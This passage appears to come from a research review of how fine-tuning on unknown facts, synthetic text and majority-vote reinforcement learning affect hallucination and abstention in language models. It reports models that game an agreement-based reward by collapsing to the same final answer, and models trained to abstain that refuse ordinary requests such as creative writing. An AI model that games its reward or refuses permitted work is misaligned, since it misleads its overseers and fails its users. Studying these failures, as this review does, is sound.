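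Asking the model about its own answer takes less compute, about one extra run per answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true, called P(True). Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the correct answers in their key, treating a low P(True) as a sign that the model didn't know the fact. When they used P(True) and repeated sampling to mark the same share of questions as unknown, the model later answered far more of the P(True) group correctly, so repeated sampling was better at identifying what the model didn't know. They describe this comparison as preliminary.

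Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor, P(IK), to estimate from the question alone whether the model knows the answer. The training label for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. Only the training questions therefore need repeated sampling, and each new question needs one run, but the predictor may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

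When there is no answer key, agreement between samples can stand in for correctness. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.3. The cost is several samples for each question, plus a second model to judge which answers match. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time, because those look exactly like knowledge.

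Some researchers look inside the model instead. Ferrando and colleagues found features, or patterns of internal activity, that distinguish names a model recognises from names it doesn't. Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits in one of its Claude models found that features for known entities suppress a default tendency to decline. Reading a feature takes a single run, but finding it requires access to the model's internals and a good deal of analysis. Recognising a name also doesn't guarantee knowledge of a given fact about it, so a famous name can suppress the tendency to decline even when the model lacks the answer. Developers can use internal signals both to sort demonstrations and as rewards.

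### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues used their four categories to test Schulman's claim. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short factual questions, such as where a person was born or who they are married to. The training sets had the same size and mix of question types but different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

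The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer, the Unknown examples were clearly harmful, and more so when they made up a larger share of the data.

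A simple equation fitted the results well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them lowers the score by about 4 points. Learning Unknown examples also worsened answers to some types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could worsen answers about who founded a company.

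The researchers also trained on one category at a time:

| Training examples | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

A model trained for 50 passes on Unknown facts got nearly half of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results, mainly because it improved answers to other MaybeKnown questions. Keeping only the facts that a model always gets right is therefore too strict a filter.

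Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" worked better still. When half the training set was Unknown, the model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers with relabelling, against 43 right and 57 wrong without it. Relabelling is therefore better overall if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. It also prevented the drop in accuracy from long training. After 50 passes, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%, while the ordinary model had fallen to 38.8%.

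### What a model writes when it has no answer

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a model can't answer a question, it copies the kind of answer it saw on unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. The model can't recall the answers to those training questions, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. It then makes the same blind guess when a user asks something unfamiliar.

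They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an openly released model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions moved towards an even split over all four.

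In a second experiment, on open-ended trivia questions, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question to see how unfamiliar it was, then trained three models. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as the questions became less familiar. The third was trained with "I don't know" equally often, but on questions picked at random, and its rate of abstaining didn't depend on familiarity. Abstentions in the training data therefore have to fall on questions the model can't answer, which is why the estimate of its knowledge matters.

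### Imitation or interference?

Researchers who replicated the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues confirmed the damage but disputed its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out facts that the base model knew well rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no unknown facts.

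To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had never seen either kind, so if learning to guess caused the damage, both should have done similar harm. After the model learned a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it fell by at most 4 points. Names that mixed realistic pieces with code did an intermediate amount of harm, and the more closely the model's internal representation of a name resembled that of a real city, the more harm the name did. The researchers conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan there.

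This is good evidence against imitation as the main cause of forgetting, with two reservations. A question about a code looks different from a question about a city, so a habit of guessing learned on codes might not carry over to real names. Also, the base model could answer all the held-out questions, while Schulman's argument is mostly about questions a model can't answer, the kind Kang and colleagues tested. Both explanations can be right, with interference making the model forget facts it knew and imitation determining what it writes when it doesn't know the answer.

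If interference is the problem, it can be reduced without filtering the data. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. To let the model learn the new facts, they added a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier snapshot of itself. This cut the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, with almost no effect on learning. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, but neither teaches a model to abstain.

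Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew so that they didn't have to estimate it. They invented people with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught a base model about some of these people in further pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, where every answer about one attribute was new to the model. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model knew.

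The overall share of unknown facts was a poor guide to the harm they did. When known examples of the same attribute stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until unknown ones dominated. Without those known examples, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. Dang and colleagues traced the errors to weaker attention to the person's name, which left the model relying more on the surrounding words, and found that the errors spread to questions with similar wording. Adding a small number of known facts late in training repaired much of the damage. These results suggest that developers should check each type of fact separately, because a dataset that is 95% known can still contain one type that is entirely new.

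### Sorting ten questions

Suppose a developer asks a base model ten questions, samples ten answers to each and checks them against a key. If eight or more answers to a question are right, the developer writes a demonstration that gives the answer plainly. If three to seven are right, the demonstration gives the answer with a hedge, such as "I think it's Punta Gorda, but I'm not sure." If two or fewer are right, the demonstration is an abstention. The counts below are invented, but several of the questions come from studies in this field.

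| Question | Right answers | How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | 10 | 0 | Answer |
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | 10 | 10 | 0 | Answer |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 10 | 10 | 0 | Answer |
| In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 9 | 9, 1 | 0.33 | Answer |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 7 | 7, 3 | 0.61 | Hedge |
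| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 5 | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | Hedge |
| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 2 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 1.33 | Abstain |
| Where is Benedict located? | 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.37 | Abstain |
| When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | 0 | ten different dates | 2.30 | Abstain |
| In which city is Chicago Rockford International Airport? | 0 | 10 | 0 | Abstain |

An answer key reveals the error in the last row, where the model answers "Chicago" every time although the airport is in Rockford. The semantic entropy of its answers is zero, so without a key a developer would class the question as one the model knows, like the capital of France.

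Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers correctly. If the true probability of a right answer about Australia is 0.7, the model will give eight or more right answers 38% of the time, which puts the question in the top group. The choice of eight and three as cut-offs should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Procedures for real training data

The best-known procedure of this kind, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), sampled one answer from the model for each training question and compared it with the label. Every demonstration kept the correct answer, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. One sample is a weak test for multiple-choice questions, because a blind guess among four options would be marked "I am sure" a quarter of the time. A variant without labels sampled ten answers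 per question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers had the highest entropy.

R-Tuning was usually better than ordinary fine-tuning at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On a multiple-choice exam, the score for this ranking rose from 51.9 to 68.9 with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The 7-billion-parameter version gained about one point, and on one set of questions from new domains it did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the demonstrations keep the correct answers, R-Tuning also trains the model on facts it doesn't know, although a single pass through the data probably limits the harm. Later users of the method often replace the answers the model doesn't know. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, uses targets such as "I don't know".

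Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a way to find out what a model knows without an existing set of questions. The model writes a factual question about a passage from its pretraining data, answers it several times without seeing the passage, and then grades its own answers against the passage. Where the answers are consistently informative but wrong, the developers add a demonstration in which the model declines to answer. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta drew on their findings.

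Long answers are harder, because one paragraph can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. FLAME, a 2024 method from Lin and colleagues, replaces the human-written answer to a factual question with one from the base model, assuming that a model's own text stays within its knowledge. But base models also fabricate, and their fabrications can end up in the demonstrations.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared FLAME with methods that examine each claim. One of these, UNIT, removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, turns each claim into five questions and samples two answers to each from the base model. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. A stronger model then rewrites the demonstration without the rejected claims,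 or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on about 3,500 demonstrations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The last column follows from their other figures:

| Method | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
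| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

FLAME didn't help here, though Becker and colleagues tested only its fine-tuning stage, without the preference training that Lin and colleagues also used. UNIT removed about 2,900 unsupported claims and almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, and the model abstained on half of the people.

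Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in the demonstrations, keeping the prompts and the 302 abstentions the same. The model abstained on 214 of the 500 people when every claim was known but on only 13 when half were unknown, and the supported share fell from 51.8% to 39.5%. As with the randomly placed "I don't know" labels, the abstentions lost most of their effect when the model was also trained on answers it couldn't have known. Removing the known claims altogether made little further difference, so partial filtering may achieve less than the straight-line equation for short questions suggests.

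### When the model abstains too often

Training a model to abstain can also make it withhold facts it knows. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple procedure that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every training question it got wrong. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on trivia questions, and from 24.7% to 15.9% on a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

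One cause is that questions with nearly identical wording can need opposite demonstrations. Before training, a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city contains Chicago O'Hare International Airport, and gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport. The demonstrations keep the first answer, which is right, and replace the second, which is wrong, with "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions in almost the same way, it may learn to abstain based on the phrasing and decline to answer both.

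Becker and colleagues found a similar drawback on UnknownBench, which mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones. In one part, where the unanswerable questions contain invented concepts, the model abstained on 51% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 79% after Recall Rewrite. But judging by their figures, abstentions on the ordinary questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Some of these were probably justified, since a small model won't know the answer to every ordinary question. Lack of knowledge doesn't justify the model's refusals on a test of following instructions, where it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

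A second cause is that the labels go out of date during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on multiple-choice questions. The probability it assigned to the right answer rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. Fine-tuning had made the model's existing knowledge easier to use, but a demonstration written beforehand would still give "I don't know" as the answer.

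The remedy, CRaFT, runs this short round of fine-tuning before choosing the final demonstrations. It drops wrongly answered questions on which the model is already improving. Of the other wrongly answered questions, it teaches the model to say "I don't know" only to those where its answers are least certain. The Rockford question would probably be excluded because the model answers it wrongly but consistently. Excluding it avoids teaching the model to refuse the O'Hare question too, but the model may go on saying that Rockford's airport is in Chicago.

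## Using text and labels the model produced itself

A model's own statements become training data in several ways, including through demonstrations written by the base model, as in FLAME. Developers use such text partly because they don't have enough good human writing. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes a demand for training text that far exceeds the supply. Model text is also cheap, and developers can generate it on any subject and in any format. Reinforcement learning requires it, and some enters datasets unintentionally, through web pages that people wrote with chatbots. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many existing datasets already contain synthetic text, which is hard to detect reliably.

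### Why fabrications do more harm than random errors

Suppose a corpus mentions someone's birthday 100 times, and 60 of the mentions are wrong. If the errors are misprints, they scatter over many dates, and the true date is still by far the most common, with 40 mentions. A model trained on this corpus would probably give the right date as its greedy answer. But if a language model wrote the 60 wrong mentions and gave 3 July every time, 3 July would be the most common date, and the trained model would probably give that instead.

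*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this idea with very small models trained on equal numbers of correct and false examples. When all the false examples followed one consistent rule, models with 3.5 million parameters gave a higher probability to the correct completion than to the false one in 47% of pairs, and larger models did no better than chance either. With two competing false rules the figure rose to 79%, and with three to 83%. However, the total probability of correct completions didn't rise, because the probability of false completions was only split among the competing rules. Text sampled from such a model would still contain many falsehoods.

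Fabrications are also harder to remove than misprints, which often look odd. A fabrication is text that some language model gave a high probability, so a filter that scores fluency will tend to keep it.

### A toy recursion

The numbers below are an illustration, not a measurement. A developer trains model 1 on error-free human text. Model 1 then writes text for training model 2, which writes text for model 3, and so on. Each model learns every error in its training text and also invents something false in place of 5% of what was still true. If x is the false share of the training text, the false share of the model's own output is

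e = x + 0.05 × (1 − x)

When each model learns only from the previous one, x is the previous model's e, and the false share after n models is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this with two remedies.

| Training text for each later model | Model 2 | Model 5 | Model 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's text | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 100% |
| Half previous model's text, half error-free human text | 7.4% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
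| Previous model's text, after a filter removes 80% of false statements and no true ones | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.25% |

With half human text, x is only half the previous model's e, and the false share settles at 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%. With the filter, x = 0.2e/(1 − 0.8e), because removing false statements also makes the corpus smaller. A filter that removes a share r of the false statements gives a long-run false share of 0.05/r, as long as r is above 0.05, so a filter that removes half of them gives 10%. Using both remedies together gives about 5.6%. Neither remedy can bring the false share below 5%, because they only reduce the false statements passed on from the previous model, and each model still adds new ones.

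The table optimistically assumes that the filter removes all kinds of false statement equally well. Many practical filters compare several samples from a model and discard the claims on which they disagree. Suppose half of the new false statements vary between samples and half are the same every time, and the filter removes 90% of the varying ones but only 10% of the consistent ones. It then removes half of the new false statements overall, so the formula gives a long-run false share of 10%. The actual share is about 35%, and 94% of the remaining false statements are consistent ones, because most of these survive each round of filtering and accumulate.

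### Model collapse

The best-known experiment on this kind of recursion is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then predicted the next 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these predictions, which formed a new dataset of the same size, and repeated the process for several generations.

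They measured perplexity on the original test articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When later generations saw no original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance got only slightly worse. The models in the second condition also trained for ten passes instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

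Shumailov and colleagues call this degradation model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, its tails. Later, its output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original. Sampling alone is enough to cause this. If a fact is expected to appear once in a generated corpus, there is about a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, and then the next model can't learn it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that, in a simple model, the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Words and facts that occurred only once are therefore the first to disappear.

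In *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) continued the process for longer. Their later models wrote mostly repetitive text. Even after fine-tuning on real data, these models did no better on language tasks than a model that started from random parameters.

All of this assumes that each generation's text replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that training sets grow instead. Meta, for example, used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama models and 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably still including the older human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model's stories either replaced the previous dataset or were added to it.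 Replacement raised the test loss with every generation. With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell for every model size and sampling setting they tried.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories. The loss still rose, though more slowly. They explain these results with a simple linear model, where the amount of error that generation i adds depends on the data:

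- With replacement, each generation adds the same amount, so ten generations add 10 units and a hundred add 100.
- With growing but fully synthetic data, generation i adds 1/i. Ten generations add 2.9 units and a hundred add 5.2, and the total has no upper limit.
- With accumulation, generation i adds 1/i². Ten generations add 1.55 units, a hundred add 1.63, and the total never exceeds 1.65.

Later theoretical work mostly supports the view that human text has to remain in the mixture. Fu and colleagues derive an upper bound on error that contains the factor (1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α, where α is the share of real data and i is the number of generations. At α = 0.5 the factor never exceeds 2. At α = 0.1 it reaches 6.5 after ten generations and can't exceed 10. As α approaches zero, the factor approaches i, so it grows without limit as the number of generations increases. *Preventing Model Collapse*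 (2026) proves that training remains stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold.

*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement. This is compatible with the work on accumulation because the two use different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing over the generations. In the 0.1% result, the model's error only stops falling as it gets more data, which is a much milder failure. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) arguing that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

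### Lost diversity and added falsehood

Most of these studies measure loss, perplexity or diversity rather than how many false statements a model makes. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), for example, defines total collapse as the point at which a model puts all its probability on a single token. The experiments on TinyStories are even less relevant to fabrication. The stories are fiction, so they can't contain false claims in the usual sense, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "real" ones.

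A model can lose diversity without fabricating more. A model that could only write that Paris is the capital of France would have collapsed completely, but it would never say anything false. A model can also fabricate while producing very diverse text, for example by inventing a different birthday for every stranger.

Shumailov and colleagues gave their models a passage about medieval church towers, and the sample outputs they print show both problems. The ninth generation had obviously collapsed and continued the passage with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But even before any recursive training, the model trained on real Wikipedia text had produced a fluent, false description of an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century".

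The two problems are probably linked, though. When a singleton disappears from the training text, a model asked about it later has to guess or abstain, and next-token training favours guessing. Recursive training could therefore lead a model to fabricate answers about facts that its training text no longer contains. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, 2026) describes collapse as a process where factual accuracy deteriorates while fluency survives, but its experiments are about detecting synthetic text and don't track factual accuracy.

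The reassuring result on accumulation may not hold for falsehoods. In the linear model, fresh errors are random and have no preferred direction, so they partly cancel out as data accumulate, whereas in the toy recursion every invention replaces something true. If each model's text is added to an equal amount of human text and all the earlier models' text, the false share still reaches 14% for the tenth model and 23% for the hundredth. It grows much more slowly than with replacement, but it keeps growing because the human share of the corpus keeps shrinking. A developer who wants the steady 9.5% has to keep adding human text, or sample it more heavily as the synthetic text accumulates.

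### Keeping only verified text

A developer who can check synthetic text may need less human text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments by Feng and colleagues (2025) and Amin and colleagues (2026) in which a verified subset of synthetic data was substantially better for training than unverified data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. The paper itself develops a theory, for linear regression, of when verification can make a model's own samples useful without additional real responses.

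These results are encouraging for tasks whose answers are easy to check. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, which adds information the model may not have had. Checking a birthday requires a record of it. A verifier that is a copy of the model that wrote the text has probably learned the same falsehoods, so it would resemble the filter in the illustration that misses nearly all the consistent errors.

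SynthSentry is useful for finding out how much of a purchased or scraped corpus came from models. It scores the whole corpus on its variety of words, its share of rare phrases and how much its perplexity varies across reference models, and it works even when the source model is unknown. Myakala tested it only at small scale and only in English. The score measures synthetic origin rather than truth, so a person's mistake would pass and a model's correct summary would count towards contamination.

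### When the majority answer becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning can also train a model on its own output, using its answers to produce labels rather than training it to imitate its text. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely used version, test-time reinforcement learning, in *TTRL*. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and 32 of the responses are used in a GRPO update. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers.

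The gains in mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500 test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Five other models in the main comparison improved on GPQA, but only by 1 to 5 points. Majority voting seems to help less when answers depend more on knowledge, although GPQA also requires reasoning.

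To see how this reward treats a false belief, take the earlier question about which city contains Chicago Rockford International Airport. Suppose that eight of ten rollouts answer "Chicago" and two give the correct answer, "Rockford". The GRPO formula gives these advantages:

| Source of the label | Each "Chicago" rollout | Each "Rockford" rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Majority vote | +0.5 | −2.0 |

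The majority label reverses the sign of every advantage. Training therefore makes "Rockford" less likely until all ten rollouts answer "Chicago". Each then earns the full reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards for this question can no longer correct the error. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is true.

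The effect on a question the model can't answer is arguably worse. Suppose that three of ten rollouts give a stranger's birthday as 3 July and the other seven each give a different date. The three matching rollouts have an advantage of +1.53 and the others −0.65, so over training the model's implied confidence in 3 July rises from 30% to nearly 100%, although it has learned nothing about the stranger. The semantic entropy of its answers falls from about 2.0 to 0, so a test based on disagreement between samples would now class the invented date as knowledge. A rollout that says "I don't know" also gets no reward unless abstaining is the most common response.

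### How self-training breaks down

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues followed this kind of training for longer and on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per question, using the majority answer as the label, and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. They tested both on separate competition problems.

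On two of the three training sets, majority labels at first did about as well as correct ones, and at its peak the self-trained model was roughly twice as accurate as the original. On the third, a set of 17,398 difficult problems called DAPO, the self-trained model reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The same happened on MATH, one of the easier sets, after more than two passes through the data.

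The collapse happens because the reward depends only on agreement. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself and so earns the maximum reward. After the collapse, the model wrote a string of essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer each time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of responses that earned the full reward, both from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0.

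In the training logs of Shafayat and colleagues, three curves moved at about the same time:

- The average majority reward jumped, as if the model had suddenly become much better.
- The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply.
- Accuracy on held-out problems with known answers fell.

A developer who watched only the reward would have seen the run's best results just as the model broke down. The KL penalty didn't prevent the breakdown, but its weight was only 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

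The collapse is an extreme failure that is easy to notice in the output. A model can also become confident in a different wrong date for each of a thousand strangers. Its answers would look normal, and its majority reward would again be high because its samples for each question would agree. Only a comparison with outside facts would reveal the problem.

### Why wrong labels can still help

Majority labels can work even when many of them are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, suggest that this is because each update combines the signals from many questions in a batch. In their measurements, a question's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

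They tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions. Flipping up to about 30% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% according to a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13. Errors from majority voting behaved like random flips in all five models the researchers examined.

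As a result, training could even correct wrong majority answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems with majority labels, it was right on 13 of those 66. Correct labels still worked better over a whole run. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones.

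There are good reasons to doubt that this extends to fabrication. The experiments use mathematics, where a method learned on one problem can help with another, whereas learning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions, though they didn't test this. Majority voting may also introduce a shared error on factual questions, because it favours a definite answer over an abstention whenever the most common response is a guess. If this happens on many questions in the same batch, training will reinforce a general habit of guessing. This prediction follows from their theory, but confirming it would require an experiment on questions the model can't answer.

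### What can fix the labels

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labelled 1% of DAPO, which was also close to the best stopping point for all their other tests. Second, they took the majority labels from the original model once and kept them fixed, which made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. Third, they trained on only the easiest third of the questions, which delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They could select the easy questions without an answer key, by how often the original model gave its most common answer.

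Wilson and colleagues reach a different conclusion about fixed labels. In their experiments, labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave a much weaker version of the correct update. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues trained for about 20 steps, when fresh labels are still improving with the model, while the collapse on DAPO came after several hundred steps. Fixed labels can't drift towards the same answer for every question, but they preserve every false belief the original model had. Selecting questions by agreement has a similar weakness, because the Rockford question would count as easy.

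Other methods try to make the vote more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question as a cross-check. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists methods that filter labels by confidence or estimate their uncertainty, and notes that most still rely on how often the model gives an answer. Rephrasing should expose errors that depend on a question's wording, but if a model has wrongly learned that the airport is in Chicago, it will probably give that answer however the question is worded.

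Wang, Wang and colleagues explain why such methods are limited in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They divide the error in majority labels into sampling variation and majority bias. Sampling variation arises because a limited number of rollouts may not reflect the model's true preferences, and more rollouts reduce it. Majority bias occurs when the model's preferred answer is wrong. More rollouts only confirm that preference, and they conclude that majority bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

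### Choices for a developer

Outside verification is therefore the most valuable addition, and a developer with a limited budget should spend it on claims that the model makes consistently. Claims on which samples disagree are already suspect, so the developer can drop them without checking them. Checking the consistent claims requires something the model didn't produce, such as a calculator, a database or a document. Automatic claim checkers can do part of this work for long answers. If no check is available, leaving the question out of training is safer than using the model's most common answer as the label.

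Human text helps even when nobody has verified it, because its errors are at least partly independent of the model's. The theory supports keeping human text at a constant share of the training data, which means setting the proportion in advance and sampling to match. If the model needs to cover rare facts, the developer should also check that the human text includes them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that generated text tends to leave out rare content, so it is unlikely to supply rare facts that the human text lacks.

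Both measures depend on knowing where each text came from. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that companies share information about the origin of text, since nobody can yet track model output across the web at scale. A single company can track its own synthetic text much more easily, by recording which model wrote each example, from what prompt and sources, and which checks it passed. If a false claim later turns out to come from one model, the developer can use these records to remove everything that depended on it. Without them, the developer soon can't tell the synthetic text from the rest of the corpus.

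The developer should set a stopping rule before starting majority-vote training. A reasonable one is to stop when accuracy on a small labelled set declines over several checks, even if the reward is still rising, and return to the best saved version of the model. If reward or KL divergence jumps suddenly, someone should read the outputs. Counting how many different final answers the model gives across unrelated questions needs no labels, and would show early on if the model had started giving the same answer to every question. If the aim is to reduce fabrication, the labelled set should include facts the model is unlikely to know, because a model could stay accurate on mathematics problems while learning to give invented birthdays consistently.

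## What happens when only the final answer is rewarded

The main danger of majority voting is that the reward may favour a wrong answer. An answer key removes this danger, but a model can still learn false statements from rollouts whose final answer is right. When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO reinforces every token of such a rollout, including those in false statements.

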